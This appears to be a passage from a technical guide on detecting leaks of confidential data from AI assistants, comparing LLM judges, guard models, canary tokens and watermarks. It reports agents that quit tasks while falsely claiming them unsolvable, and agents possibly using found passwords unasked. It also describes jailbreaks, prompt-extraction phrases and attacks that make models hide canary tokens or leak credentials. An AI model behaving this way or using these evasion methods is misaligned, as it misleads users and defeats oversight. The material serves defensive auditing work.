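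*PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a prompt of this kind. Its judge counts full or partial matches, paraphrases and inferences stated explicitly in the answer as leaks, and it refers ambiguous cases to a person. A refusal counts as a leak only if it adds a name or detail that wasn't in the question.

The auditor must also determine whether the recipient was entitled to the information. The auditor can include the access policy in the judge's prompt, but if the organization lists who may know each fact, ordinary software can check the recipient against that list more reliably. The judge then only has to decide which facts the answer conveyed.

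Some judges return a confidence score, and the auditor has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as a flag. Suppose people have labelled 200 answers and marked 50 as leaks. A threshold of 60 out of 100 might catch 48 leaks and wrongly flag nine harmless answers, while a threshold of 80 might catch 44 and wrongly flag two. The auditor should fix the threshold before looking at new answers, because otherwise they could easily keep adjusting it until the results looked good.

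Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *Facts Without Rules*, a study of how restrictions on a fact get lost when one agent summarizes a conversation for another. Their judge labelled each output as an exact disclosure, a paraphrase, a category inference or none of these. If the secret were an appointment with an immigration lawyer, mentioning "a legal appointment" would presumably be a category inference. They fixed the threshold on hand-labelled outputs from one experiment, then applied it to later ones.

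In one later experiment, agents received only a vague warning such as "use discretion". The judge's recall was 0.978 on outputs from GPT-5-mini and 0.949 on outputs from DeepSeek-R1-32B, with precision above 0.97 for both. These results are excellent, but they are weak evidence about false alarms because few of the outputs were harmless. The researchers hand-checked 50 outputs per model, and their counts imply that 46 from GPT-5-mini and 39 from DeepSeek-R1-32B were leaks. If the judge had wrongly flagged one of the four harmless GPT-5-mini outputs, its false-positive rate for that model would have been 25%, yet its precision would still have been about 0.98.

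In another experiment, the judge flagged outputs that a search for known phrases and aliases missed. Of 720 outputs, the search flagged 219 and the judge flagged 291. But in two of the 15 test conditions, the judge flagged one output fewer than the search did, so it is worth running both.

The same threshold worked less well after the researchers used software to delete the forbidden phrases from the agents' summaries. A phrase search of the final outputs found nothing, while the judge flagged 31 of 288 outputs for one model and 39 of 288 for the other. Some of these flags were probably correct, since two outside annotators both found a leak in 10 of 130 sampled outputs. But the judge also flagged generic references to sensitive subjects, and Wang, Goyal and colleagues treat the human labels as authoritative for this experiment.

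The annotators disagreed with each other on 27 outputs, and their Cohen's kappa was only 0.39. Kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people each flag a fifth of the outputs at random, they will agree on about 68% of outputs (0.2² + 0.8²), mostly because both leave most unflagged. Actual agreement of 80% would therefore give a kappa of only about 0.38.

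### Judges that don't know the secret

A general safety classifier, or guard model, is trained to flag broad kinds of harmful text. It is convenient because the organization doesn't have to give it any secrets, but without them it can't identify a sentence about a factory in Leeds as confidential.

*Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) tested two guard models on answers from 13 language models. Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of 0.01 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B had 0.17. The study's own AI judges found sensitive content in 78% of unprotected answers. On answers like those, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.88, so the guard models must have missed nearly all the sensitive content.

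However, this test is a poor guide to leaks of company secrets because it counts content that isn't confidential as sensitive. Its definition covers inferences about someone's religion or politics, damage to reputations, and false claims that could endanger the public, such as the claim that disinfectant cures COVID-19.

*PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison. It used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, to ask five models for personal details about 50 people. Human annotators labelled 350 of the answers, 218 of them as disclosures. A majority vote of 12 guard models agreed with these labels on 50.7% of answers, whereas calling every answer a disclosure would have agreed on 62%.

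Ordinary language models acting as judges did better, though they saw only the prompt and the answer. The best agreed with the human labels on 80.3% of answers. Some judges couldn't read encoded text. Others disagreed about whether a fictional story, or advice on where to find someone's details, counted as a disclosure. An auditor can settle these disagreements by defining disclosure more clearly, but judges that can't read encoded text need extra software.

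Nakka and colleagues therefore gave a model 33 tools, including decoders for Morse code and other encodings, and raised agreement to 85.4%. The choice of model seems to explain much of the gain. With a different model and the same tools, agreement was only 81.1%, barely above the best judge without tools.

The researchers believe the personal details they asked for were not in the email collection they took the people's names from, so many of the "disclosed" details were probably invented. A judge without the real values can tell that an answer looks like a disclosure, but not whether the information is true.

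In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) trained models on fictitious 16-character codes and then tried to extract the codes. An appendix compares six judges on 26,854 stored outputs. Three were text-matching programs that had the correct code. The other three were a keyword rule, Llama Guard 3, and Qwen3-32B, none of which had it. Feng and Stiller asked Qwen3-32B whether the answer revealed or encoded the requested code.

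The appendix also reports a precision of 56.37% for a detector separate from these six, which flags any string of 16 characters from the alphabet used for the codes. Of the 11,400 outputs it flagged, 6,426 contained the correct code and 4,974 had the wrong value. It missed no real leaks, because any output containing the code also contains such a string. But an investigator who didn't have the code could not have separated the real leaks from the wrong values.

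Feng and Stiller chart the leak rate each of the six judges reported against the true rate. This shows whether a judge overcounts leaks, but not whether it flags the right outputs, since a judge could flag exactly 6,426 outputs and still be wrong about many of them.

### The results side by side

Other benchmarks tested judges that were told clearly what was protected. The judge in *AgentCIScope* (2026) had a privacy contract for each task. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), the judge and a human reviewer received the same secret and the same rule, which counted an answer as a leak only if it revealed the core details completely and explicitly.

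| Detector | What it had to go on | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (Wang, Goyal and colleagues) | The protected content | 50 outputs per model | Recall 98% and 95%, precision above 97% |
| Judge (*AgentCIScope*) | A privacy contract | 157 protected attributes | 95.5% agreement with people |
| Judge (*PrivacyBench*) | The secret and a strict definition | 100 conversations | 93% agreement |
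| Judge with tools (Nakka and colleagues) | Prompt, answer and 33 tools | 350 answers | 85.4% agreement |
| Best single judge (same study) | Prompt and answer | Same | 80.3% agreement |
| Best guard model (same study) | No reference secret | Same | 69.2% agreement |
| Shape detector (Feng and Stiller) | The format of the secret | 26,854 outputs | Precision 56.4%, recall 100% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B (Suleymanov and colleagues) | No reference secret | Answers from 13 models | F1 0.17 |
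| Llama Guard 4 (same study) | No reference secret | Same | F1 0.01 |

The tests used different texts and measures, so small differences in this table aren't meaningful. The large gap between detectors that were told what to look for and those that weren't is more informative. *AgentCIScope* attributes its judge's accuracy largely to the clear contracts and to having the judge point to the leaked content. Accuracy also depends on the mix of answers, since jailbreaks tend to produce encoded and half-refused answers that would be difficult for any reader to judge.

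High agreement can also come from a narrow definition of a leak. Under *PrivacyBench*'s strict rule, hints don't count as leaks, and some of the judge's errors came from flagging partial disclosures. Agreement of 93% therefore doesn't show that a judge can find implied disclosures. The experiment with deleted phrases is probably the best evidence on those, and in it the judge flagged too much and people often disagreed. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group conversations, reports agreement of 94% to 96%, but on only 103 samples.

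The choice of judge can also change a comparison between assistants. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), judges built on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet agreed with human labels on 86.7% and 82.1% of 400 outputs. The Sonnet judge gave Anthropic's models a violation rate 1.14 times the average for all models, while the GPT-4o judge put them slightly below average. An organization comparing two products would need to use the same judge for both and repeat the comparison with a second judge.

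### Classifiers for dangerous content

General classifiers are a better fit for dangerous content, because recognizing it usually doesn't require knowing the recipient or a particular secret. AI companies run them on live conversations to block help with weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage system from January 2026. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

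The refusal rate puts an upper bound on how much harmless traffic the system blocks, but it doesn't measure recall. The evidence on missed content comes from over 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks, in which no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. This shows that the system resists attackers, but it doesn't measure what share of dangerous answers the system would find in an archive. Transcripts don't normally include activations, so to use the probe, an auditor would probably have to run each saved conversation through the model again.

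According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the company's August risk report, the blocking classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also stopped the system from recording flags, so Anthropic had to scan the archived raw transcripts in 2026.

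It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

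Knowing where each transcript came from cut the number to read from 1,197 to 92. Excluding the red-teaming transcripts was risky, because Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have obtained a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Reading 30 of them was a sensible check, but a sample that small could easily miss a few bad cases. The scan covered only what people asked, so it could have missed a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. The Next Web gives no estimate of the scan's recall.

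### A hundred leaks in a million answers

Suppose 100 of an organization's million saved answers are leaks, and its AI judge has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The judge flags 95 of the leaks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless answers. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are real, a precision of 0.94%. If a person needs two minutes to compare each flagged answer with its source and the access rules, reviewing them all takes 336 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work.

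The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the flags to be real. Even a rate of 0.05% would produce 500 false flags, and only 16% of all flags would be real.

The false-positive rate may also be much higher on an organization's own data than in a published test. *CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to identify prompts that sought sensitive details from cybersecurity models. GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 1.57% of harmless prompts in one dataset and 9.98% in another. On a million harmless answers, the first rate would produce about 16,000 false flags and the second about 100,000, though the test used an older model and covered prompts rather than answers.

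The auditor can reduce the reading by running a second judge on the flagged answers, or by using the audit log to select answers for which the assistant opened a restricted file. The table assumes that the second judge has the same recall as the first, and that the log narrows the search to 20,000 answers containing 90 of the 100 leaks:

| Method | Real leaks flagged | False flags | Precision | Reading time |
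|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, all answers | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| Second judge with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% | 6 hours |
| Second judge that repeats half of the false flags | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 170 hours |
| One judge, 20,000 answers selected from the log | 86 | 199 | 30% | 10 hours |
| The same, with a false-positive rate of 10% | 86 | 1,991 | 4% | 69 hours |

A second judge helps greatly if its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's. Two language models with the same instructions may make the same mistakes. For example, both might mistake a harmless answer about a sensitive subject for a disclosure. Adding judges can also make the result worse. In the study by Nakka and colleagues, a majority vote of five judges agreed with people on 70.4% of answers, about ten percentage points less than the best judge alone.

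Narrowing by file access misses leaks that came from the assistant's memory, from pasted text or from files missing from the log. The false-positive rate will probably also rise, as in the last row, because harmless answers based on restricted files look more like leaks. But the auditor can also use the log to identify which document to give the judge. The judge can then compare each answer with a known secret, the task judges did best in the published tests.

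Human readers can remove false flags but can't recover leaks that an earlier step dropped. They also make mistakes, so two people should read each difficult case independently. If they can't agree, the auditor can report the case as unresolved instead of counting it as harmless. Wang, Goyal and colleagues did this with their 27 disputed outputs.

### Checking a scanner before relying on its counts

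*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several other organizations, describes how to validate a scanner, its term for any automatic detector that runs over logs. After running the scanner, the auditor selects a sample that includes flagged answers, unflagged answers and cases near the threshold. People label the sample without seeing the scanner's results, and the auditor compares their labels with the scanner's. Subjective questions need several labelers. If the auditor changes the underlying model, the whole scanner needs validating again.

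They also recommend requiring the scanner to quote the relevant passage, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't there. A simple program can then check that the quoted passage appears in the answer. Long transcripts are better split into parts, but together the parts must cover the whole transcript. In the tests by Feng and Stiller, the Qwen3-32B judge received only the first 1,000 characters of each answer, so it could not have detected a code that came later.

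A judge can score well even when its definition of what to look for is incomplete. Dubois and colleagues built a scanner to find agents that refused their tasks, and it reached an F1 of 0.998 on the yes-or-no question. When they reviewed the results, they found agents that had given up while claiming the task was unsolvable. Their definition of an indirect refusal hadn't mentioned this case, so they revised it and ran the scanner again. A definition of disclosure could also omit cases, such as a refusal that confirms a secret project exists.

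Measuring recall is harder when leaks are rare. In the example of a million answers, the judge misses five leaks among 989,906 unflagged answers. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers would have about a 0.5% chance of including one of them. If the sample contained no leaks, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of unflagged answers were leaks. That would allow for nearly 3,000 missed leaks and a recall as low as 3%.

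Planting known leaks gives a more useful estimate of the judge's recall. People who haven't seen the judge's instructions could write 100 leaks, including paraphrases and hints, and the auditor could mix them into the copy of the archive that the judge reads. If the judge flags 95 of them, its recall on leaks of this kind is probably between 89% and 98%. This estimate may not apply to real leaks that are subtler than the planted ones, so the auditor should report recall separately for verbatim, paraphrased and implied leaks.

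An auditor may also want to estimate the total number of leaks without reading every flag. If *q* is the share of answers flagged, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

estimated share of leaks = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This kind of correction can work well when leaks are common, as they are in many benchmarks. *PDC-Bench* corrected its rates for judge error, and its qualitative conclusions did not change. In the example, the formula correctly gives 100 leaks if the auditor knows that the false-positive rate is exactly 1%. With the same flags, an estimate of 0.9% would give 1,163 leaks, and an estimate of 1.1% would give a negative number. When leaks are this rare, the auditor should count only those that people have confirmed and report the total as a minimum.

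## How well do canary tokens reveal a leak?

A canary token is a unique string or fake record that an organization plants in advance and that has no reason to appear anywhere else. A simple search can find the token in a saved answer, so no AI judge has to decide what the answer means. When leaks are rare, most of an AI judge's flags are false. In *AgentLeak*, a search for planted tokens raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the leaks.

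### From doctored copies to fake credentials

Intelligence agencies have long given each suspected leaker a slightly different copy of a document to see which wording leaked. Tom Clancy called this a "canary trap" in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games*. Map publishers are said to have added invented roads to catch rivals who copied their maps.

The security researcher Lance Spitzner collected such tricks under the name "honeytokens" in an article published by Symantec (2003). His best-known example is a hospital that adds a record for a nonexistent patient called John F. Kennedy. Nobody is treating this patient, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping. In another example, a fake email gives the chief financial officer a login for a decoy server. Anyone who tries the login has probably been reading the officer's mail, and putting a different login in each executive's mailbox would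 show whose mail was read.

Some administrators were already planting fake records. *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS* (Knobbe, 2003), a mailing-list post, mentions spreadsheets of bogus usernames and passwords, and bogus customers in a banking application. *PHANTOM* (2026) reviews later versions, including honeywords, which are decoys stored among real password hashes, and Canarytokens, an online service that supplies links and documents that raise an alarm when opened.

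### Tokens to search for and tokens that call home

Some tokens do nothing until an auditor searches for them. The organization keeps a list of its tokens and searches for each one in saved answers, tool calls and messages between agents. This can work months after a leak, but only on text that somebody saved.

Other tokens send an alert when someone uses them. A document can contact the organization's server when someone opens it, a link can record each visit, and a fake password can trigger an alert when someone tries to log in with it. These alerts can reach the organization even after the material has left its systems, and they often include a time and an IP address.

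Canary documents that alert their owner by contacting a server when opened tend not to work when an AI assistant reads them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains that these documents fail when the reader is offline or when a service removes macros and other active content, which it describes as typical when a language model takes in a file. An assistant could therefore summarize a contract containing a canary for the wrong person without triggering an alert. Canary links can also raise false alarms, because an assistant or a mail scanner may visit one just to preview the page.

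A fake credential is more robust because it is ordinary text. It remains when text is extracted from a file, an auditor can search for it, and it still raises an alarm if someone uses it.

### What a hit proves

What an investigator can conclude from a token depends on where the organization put it:

| Location of the token | What a hit shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The answer reproduced part of the hidden instructions | Whether the rest came out, and whether the user was trying to get them |
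| Retrieved document | Text from that document, or from a copy of it, reached the answer | Whether the recipient was entitled to the text |
| Fake database record | The answer drew on the database that holds the record | Whether the user wanted that record or a broad query picked it up |
| Fake credential, found in an answer | The assistant disclosed the credential | Whether anyone tried to use it |
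| Fake credential, used at a login | A person or program obtained it and tried it | Whether it came from the assistant |

When a token from a retrieved document appears in the assistant's output, it shows that the assistant copied text but, as with any text match, not whether the recipient was entitled to that text. If every document has the same token, the match also does not show which one the assistant copied.

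A hit on a fake record is weaker evidence of wrongdoing by the user when an assistant does the searching. Spitzner's reasoning depends on a person choosing to open the Kennedy record. An assistant retrieves whatever seems relevant, so a nurse who asks for a list of patients with overdue blood tests could receive the fake patient without having heard of him. Spitzner accepted that a hit might only indicate a problem, since a confused employee could have caused it, but with an assistant the user may not have made any mistake.

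A login with a fake password is strong evidence that the password got out. To trace the leak to the assistant, the organization must have placed the password only where the assistant could read it, such as in its hidden instructions. The login may also come from software rather than a person, because an agent that found the password during a task could try it without being asked.

A canary hit can help identify which copy of a dataset leaked, as in a recent case that did not involve an AI assistant. In April 2026 the Centurion Project, a separatist group in Alberta, put a searchable database of voters online. Global News reports that it contained the names and addresses of millions of people and stayed up for days. Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) says the agency marks each copy of the voter list with features that identify its recipient. According to a CBC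 court report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Elections Alberta Investigating Provincial Elector List Published by Separatist Activists*, each copy includes fictitious names, and investigators traced the database to the copy that the Republican Party of Alberta had legitimately received.

The fake names identified the copy, but they could not show who had passed it on or who else had it. To find that out, Elections Alberta obtained a court order requiring both organizations to name everyone they had given the list to.

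### The chance of a coincidence

A random token is very unlikely to match anything by accident. If it has 16 characters, each chosen from 32 symbols, there are 32¹⁶ = 2⁸⁰ possible tokens, so the probability of a chance match is 2⁻⁸⁰ per comparison. Searching a million answers of 1,000 characters each for 10,000 different tokens takes about 10¹³ comparisons. The chance of even one accidental match is less than one in 100 billion.

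Short tokens are more likely to appear by accident. An eight-character hexadecimal token (digits 0–9 and letters a–f) has 2³² possible values, so it has about a 21% chance of appearing by accident in a billion characters of random hexadecimal text. Saved answers are mostly ordinary language, but technical logs can contain a lot of hexadecimal text.

A genuine match can still be a false alarm. An administrator may have asked the assistant about the token, or the assistant may have retrieved the organization's own list of tokens. Storing the list where the assistant can't read it prevents the second case.

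### The chance of catching a leak

A leak can go unnoticed because the document had no token or because the token did not make it into the answer. Let *f* be the fraction of documents with a token and *s* the probability that a token survives into the answer when its document leaks. Each leaked document then has a probability *fs* of exposing itself. If *k* documents leak independently, the probability that none of them does so is (1 − *fs*)ᵏ, so

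probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *fs*)ᵏ

With tokens in 5% of documents and a survival probability of 50%, *fs* is 0.025. A leak of one document has a 2.5% chance of detection, and a leak of 20 has about a 40% chance. These are the results for some other values:

| Documents with a token | Survival probability | 1 document leaks | 20 leak | 100 leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 40% | 92% |
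| 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% |
| All | 50% | 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| All | 2% | 2% | 33% | 87% |

The formula overestimates the chance of detection if the documents leak in the same conversation, because a model that paraphrases one document will probably paraphrase the others. If half of all conversations preserve every token and the other half preserve none, the detection probability is *s*(1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ). For 100 documents with tokens in 5% of them, it falls from 92% to about 50%, and more documents cannot raise it above 50%.

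The probability that a canary token survives in the assistant's output depends mostly on what the user asks for. Suppose the token "7QK2-M9XD-4TRB-W3HP" comes just before the confidential sentence about the Leeds factory. If a user gets the assistant to repeat the whole document word for word, the token will probably appear with the sentence. But if a user asks who is buying the factory, the assistant can answer "Norvale" and leave out the token, which is irrelevant to the question.

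A model ignores text that doesn't help with its task, so a meaningless token rarely appears in either harmless answers or paraphrases. A relevant token would be more likely to survive a paraphrase but would also cause more false alarms. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses canaries to test how much a model reveals from its input, and some of those canaries are false facts. A false fact in a company document, such as an invented code name for the factory sale, might survive a paraphrase, but employees could believe it.

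### Vigil and Rebuff: leaked instructions without the token

Even verbatim copying doesn't guarantee that the token appears in the answer. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested the canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source tools for detecting attacks on assistants. Both tools put a random string in front of the assistant's system instructions and raise an alarm if the string appears in an answer.

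Gakh and Bahsi built an assistant on GPT-3.5 that could list and read documents. They prepared 11,000 prompts that got it to reveal its instructions, 1,000 for each of 11 techniques. Some simply asked for the instructions. Others told the model to ignore earlier commands, made it begin with "Absolutely sure!", or replaced letters with similar-looking symbols. They kept only prompts that worked, so an ideal check would have caught all 11,000.

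With default settings, Vigil's canary check caught none of the prompts, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% for any technique. The model had repeated its instructions without the token. Gakh and Bahsi suggest that it did not treat the token as part of the "instructions" or "initial prompt" the user asked for. Vigil also surrounds its token with symbols that the model seemed to treat as comment markers.

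Moving the token into the middle of the instructions did not help Vigil and barely helped Rebuff. Rebuff's check improved much more when Gakh and Bahsi added a line telling the model that the token was secret and that it should include the token only if someone asked for it or for the instructions. Detection then averaged 72%, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the technique. Plain requests for the instructions were the hardest to catch.

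With the added line, the check relied on the model to recognize a request for its instructions and respond with the token. The model can also mistake a harmless prompt for such a request. Gakh and Bahsi don't give a separate false-positive rate for the modified check, but Rebuff as a whole wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless prompts, and its other detectors account for at most 2.8%. The modified check therefore seems to have raised a false alarm on at least 0.6% of harmless prompts.

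These percentages probably don't apply to current assistants. The same prompts extracted the instructions from GPT-4o only about 2% of the time and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19% of the time. Gakh and Bahsi did not report how the canary checks performed on those models. An organization has to test whether its own model reproduces the token, which it can do by asking the assistant to repeat its instructions.

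For system instructions, fingerprinting is simpler than using a canary token because the organization already has the full text to search for. Gakh and Bahsi note that this search works even if the model omits the token. Neither method finds instructions that the model has encoded or rewritten.

### CanaryRAG: a second answer as a check

CanaryRAG has the best published results for canary tokens in retrieved documents. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced it. It protects against attackers who try to rebuild an assistant's private document collection by asking it many questions.

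CanaryRAG inserts random strings, called canary tokens, into the retrieved passages just before the model receives them, so *f* equals 1 in the formula. The stored documents stay unchanged. The model answers the user, and the software stops the answer if a token appears in it. At the same time, a second, smaller model receives the user's request along with an instruction to reproduce the tokens. If it fails, the software assumes that the request includes an instruction to hide them, and raises an alarm.

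Xie and colleagues tested the system against a plain attack and two designed to evade it. The attacker told the model to omit unusual strings in one evasive attack and asked for encoded, reversed, translated or paraphrased output in the other. In both, the attacker also put the harmful request at the end of a harmless one, so that the second model would reproduce the tokens before reaching the harmful request.

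| Attack | Detected without the second model | Detected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain extraction | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Instruction to omit the tokens | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Encoded or reworded output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

An auditor who only searches saved answers can get only the results in the middle column. To get those in the last column, the organization has to run the second model during the conversation and save its alarms, or keep the prompts and retrieved passages so that an auditor can run it later. An alarm from the second model also proves less than a token in an answer, because it is evidence that someone tried to hide copying but does not show that any restricted text came out.

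Token position made some difference. Against evasive attacks, the detection rate was 88.4% with tokens between passages and 94.1% with tokens at the beginning of sentences. Tokens at the ends of sentences did almost as well (93.0%), but the model could copy a whole sentence before triggering the alarm.

Xie and colleagues measured how much text still leaked by running two published extraction attacks on three assistants, with up to 1,500 attempts each. The attacks recovered between 50% and 97% of the passages without protection and between 0.2% and 8.8% with CanaryRAG, even though the attacker could continue after being detected. The assistants used small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might copy or omit canary tokens at different rates.

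The tokens had almost no effect on ordinary answers. Their similarity scores against reference answers fell by 0.002 or 0.003 on each of three datasets, for example from 0.517 to 0.515. Response times hardly changed, though running the second model raised total computation by about 90%.

Harmless questions triggered false alarms 0.08% to 0.15% of the time. That is very low for a live defense, but in the earlier example of 100 leaks among a million answers, only about 6% to 11% of the alarms would point to real leaks.

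Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms. If a harmless question has a 0.15% chance of causing an alarm, a user who asks 100 questions has about a 14% chance of causing at least one but only a 0.05% chance of causing three or more. This assumes that false alarms are independent, which may not be true of someone who asks the same kind of question every day. Waiting for several alarms also works only against bulk extraction, because a person who takes one secret may cause one alarm or none.

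The system isn't designed to address most conversational leaks. Xie and colleagues state that they aim to prevent large-scale reconstruction and don't guarantee the privacy of any individual fact. They argue that paraphrases are of little use to an attacker who wants to rebuild a collection, since they lose detail and may include things the model made up. That is reasonable for a stolen technical manual, but a competitor who wants to know who is buying the Leeds factory needs only the buyer's name, which a paraphrase can still reveal.

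### Fake credentials and a monitor inside the model

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (June 2026), Chauhan and Revankar tested fake credentials together with a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. They wanted to detect prompt injections that get an agent to reveal passwords or access keys.

The system has three main parts. The first generates fake credentials that resemble real ones in length, characters and format, then searches the model's output for them. The second examines the model's activations just before it starts to answer and compares them with those from harmless prompts. A small classifier then predicts whether the model is about to use a credential from its input. The third part adds up small signs of leakage over a whole conversation.

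On attacks that took place in a single exchange, the results were:

| Method | Attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for fake credentials | 30% | 0% |
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Both of the above | 82% | 15% |
| Activation monitor alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full system without the activation monitor | 71% | 0.8% |
| Full system | 94% | 1.8% |

The search for fake credentials produced no false positives but missed 70% of the attacks. In a separate small test, it found every leaked token, so it probably missed few that appeared in plain text. The missed attacks more likely involved encoded output or did not touch a fake credential.

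Chauhan and Revankar also give a formula for attacks that take only one credential. If the model's input contains *r* real credentials and *h* fake ones, and the attacker picks one at random, then

probability of detection = *h* / (*r* + *h*) × (1 − *β*)

where *β* is the chance that the detector misses a fake credential that has leaked. With two real credentials, eight fake ones and a *β* of 1%, the probability is about 79%. It falls to nearly zero if the attacker can tell which credentials are real, for instance because a nearby line reads "use this key for the billing database". An attacker who copies all ten will take the fakes whether or not they can recognize them.

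Slow leaks were much harder to catch. Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns each in which the attacker extracted a little information at a time. Searching each answer for fake credentials caught 6% of these conversations, while the cumulative score caught 90%. An auditor who later searched the transcript one message at a time would have the same difficulty, because no message contains the complete token.

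The study excludes some routes that matter in real investigations: a malicious model provider, a compromise of the software that runs the agent, and credentials passed in the arguments of tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar call the last of these a severe blind spot, because agents often use credentials in tool calls and not in visible text. They recommend applying the same checks to tool calls before the agent sends them. If the organization saved the tool calls, an auditor can at least search them for the fake credentials.

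Like Anthropic's probe, the activation monitor is of limited use after a leak, because transcripts don't normally include activations and companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide them. Without the monitor, the system's detection rate was 71%. Chauhan and Revankar tested the monitor only on open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they describe their results as preliminary.

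### The upkeep of fake records

Spitzner considered the low cost of honeytokens one of their main attractions, since they require only a fake file or record. That is fair for a file that nobody should open, but a fake record in a database that an assistant searches all day needs more care. The assistant may include the record in a total, recommend contacting the fake customer, or give the record to someone doing legitimate work.

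The number of fake records in an answer can help distinguish legitimate work from theft. Suppose a database has 100,000 records, 100 of them fake, and the assistant handles 1,000 legitimate queries a day that each return 20 records. If the fakes are as likely to appear as any other record, about 2% of these queries will return at least one, causing about 20 false alarms a day. Someone who copies 5,000 records has a 99% chance of taking at least one fake.

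If the organization investigates only when a query returns two or more fakes, false alarms drop to about one every five days, and the chance of catching the bulk copy falls only slightly, to 96%. But this rule can't catch someone who takes a single record. A thief could also avoid it by spreading the copying over many small queries, unless the organization adds up the fakes each user receives.

Organizations can also design fake records that ordinary queries rarely return, such as a patient with no appointments or test results. This reduces false alarms but makes the records easier to recognize as fake. A mailing-list copy of Thompson's (2003) article on Spitzner's idea includes a skeptical response from the hacker Adrian Lamo, who said he ran credit checks to confirm that social security numbers were real. Spitzner replied that the alarm should go off as soon as anyone accessed the record.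 That reply is less convincing for an assistant, which may access the record during legitimate work.

Spitzner gave the example of planting the card number 4356974837584710, but a careful thief could use a simple program to discard it because it fails the Luhn checksum. Changing the last digit to 1 would make it pass, though the organization would then need to make sure that the number didn't belong to a real customer.

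AI may make unconvincing fakes easier to spot. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI attack agent identified decoy computers 97% of the time when its prompt included clues for recognizing them, and 19% of the time without the clues. The test did not cover fake records, but an agent could look for similar signs in them, such as a customer who has never bought anything. *PHANTOM* adds details that fit the organization to make fake credentials more convincing.

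Realistic fakes also go out of date, as when a fake employee still has a job title that the company has abolished. Somebody has to update them, keep them out of financial totals and mailings, and replace any that an investigation has exposed. Inserting tokens at retrieval, as CanaryRAG does, avoids most of this work because the tokens never enter the stored documents.

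## Can watermarks trace a leaked text to the assistant or document it came from?

If a journalist receives three anonymous paragraphs about a company's sale of its Leeds factory, the company will want to know which assistant, if any, wrote them and which confidential document supplied the facts. A watermark in a model's output can link the wording to the model, and one in a document can link the content to that document or even to one copy of it.

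Evidence that an assistant wrote a text doesn't show that the assistant disclosed anything restricted. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a communications team could use Claude just to clean up or translate its own press release and end up with text that carries Claude's watermark, although the facts would have come from the team.

If the company saved its own assistant's answers, it can search them for the three paragraphs and doesn't need a watermark. Watermarks in a model's output are more useful when the transcripts are gone, or when the text may have come from an assistant that somebody else runs.

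### The green-list watermark

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from many candidates with different probabilities. *BiMark* (2025) describes how the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes those probabilities. Before each choice, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into green and red lists, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. In the original version, the division also depends on the preceding token, so a word can be green in one sentence and red in the next.

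Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists for a suspicious text and count its green tokens. If *g* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, an unmarked text of *T* tokens should have about *gT* green ones. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that the count *G* then follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes coin tosses. The test measures how far the count exceeds its expected value, in standard deviations:

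*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*))

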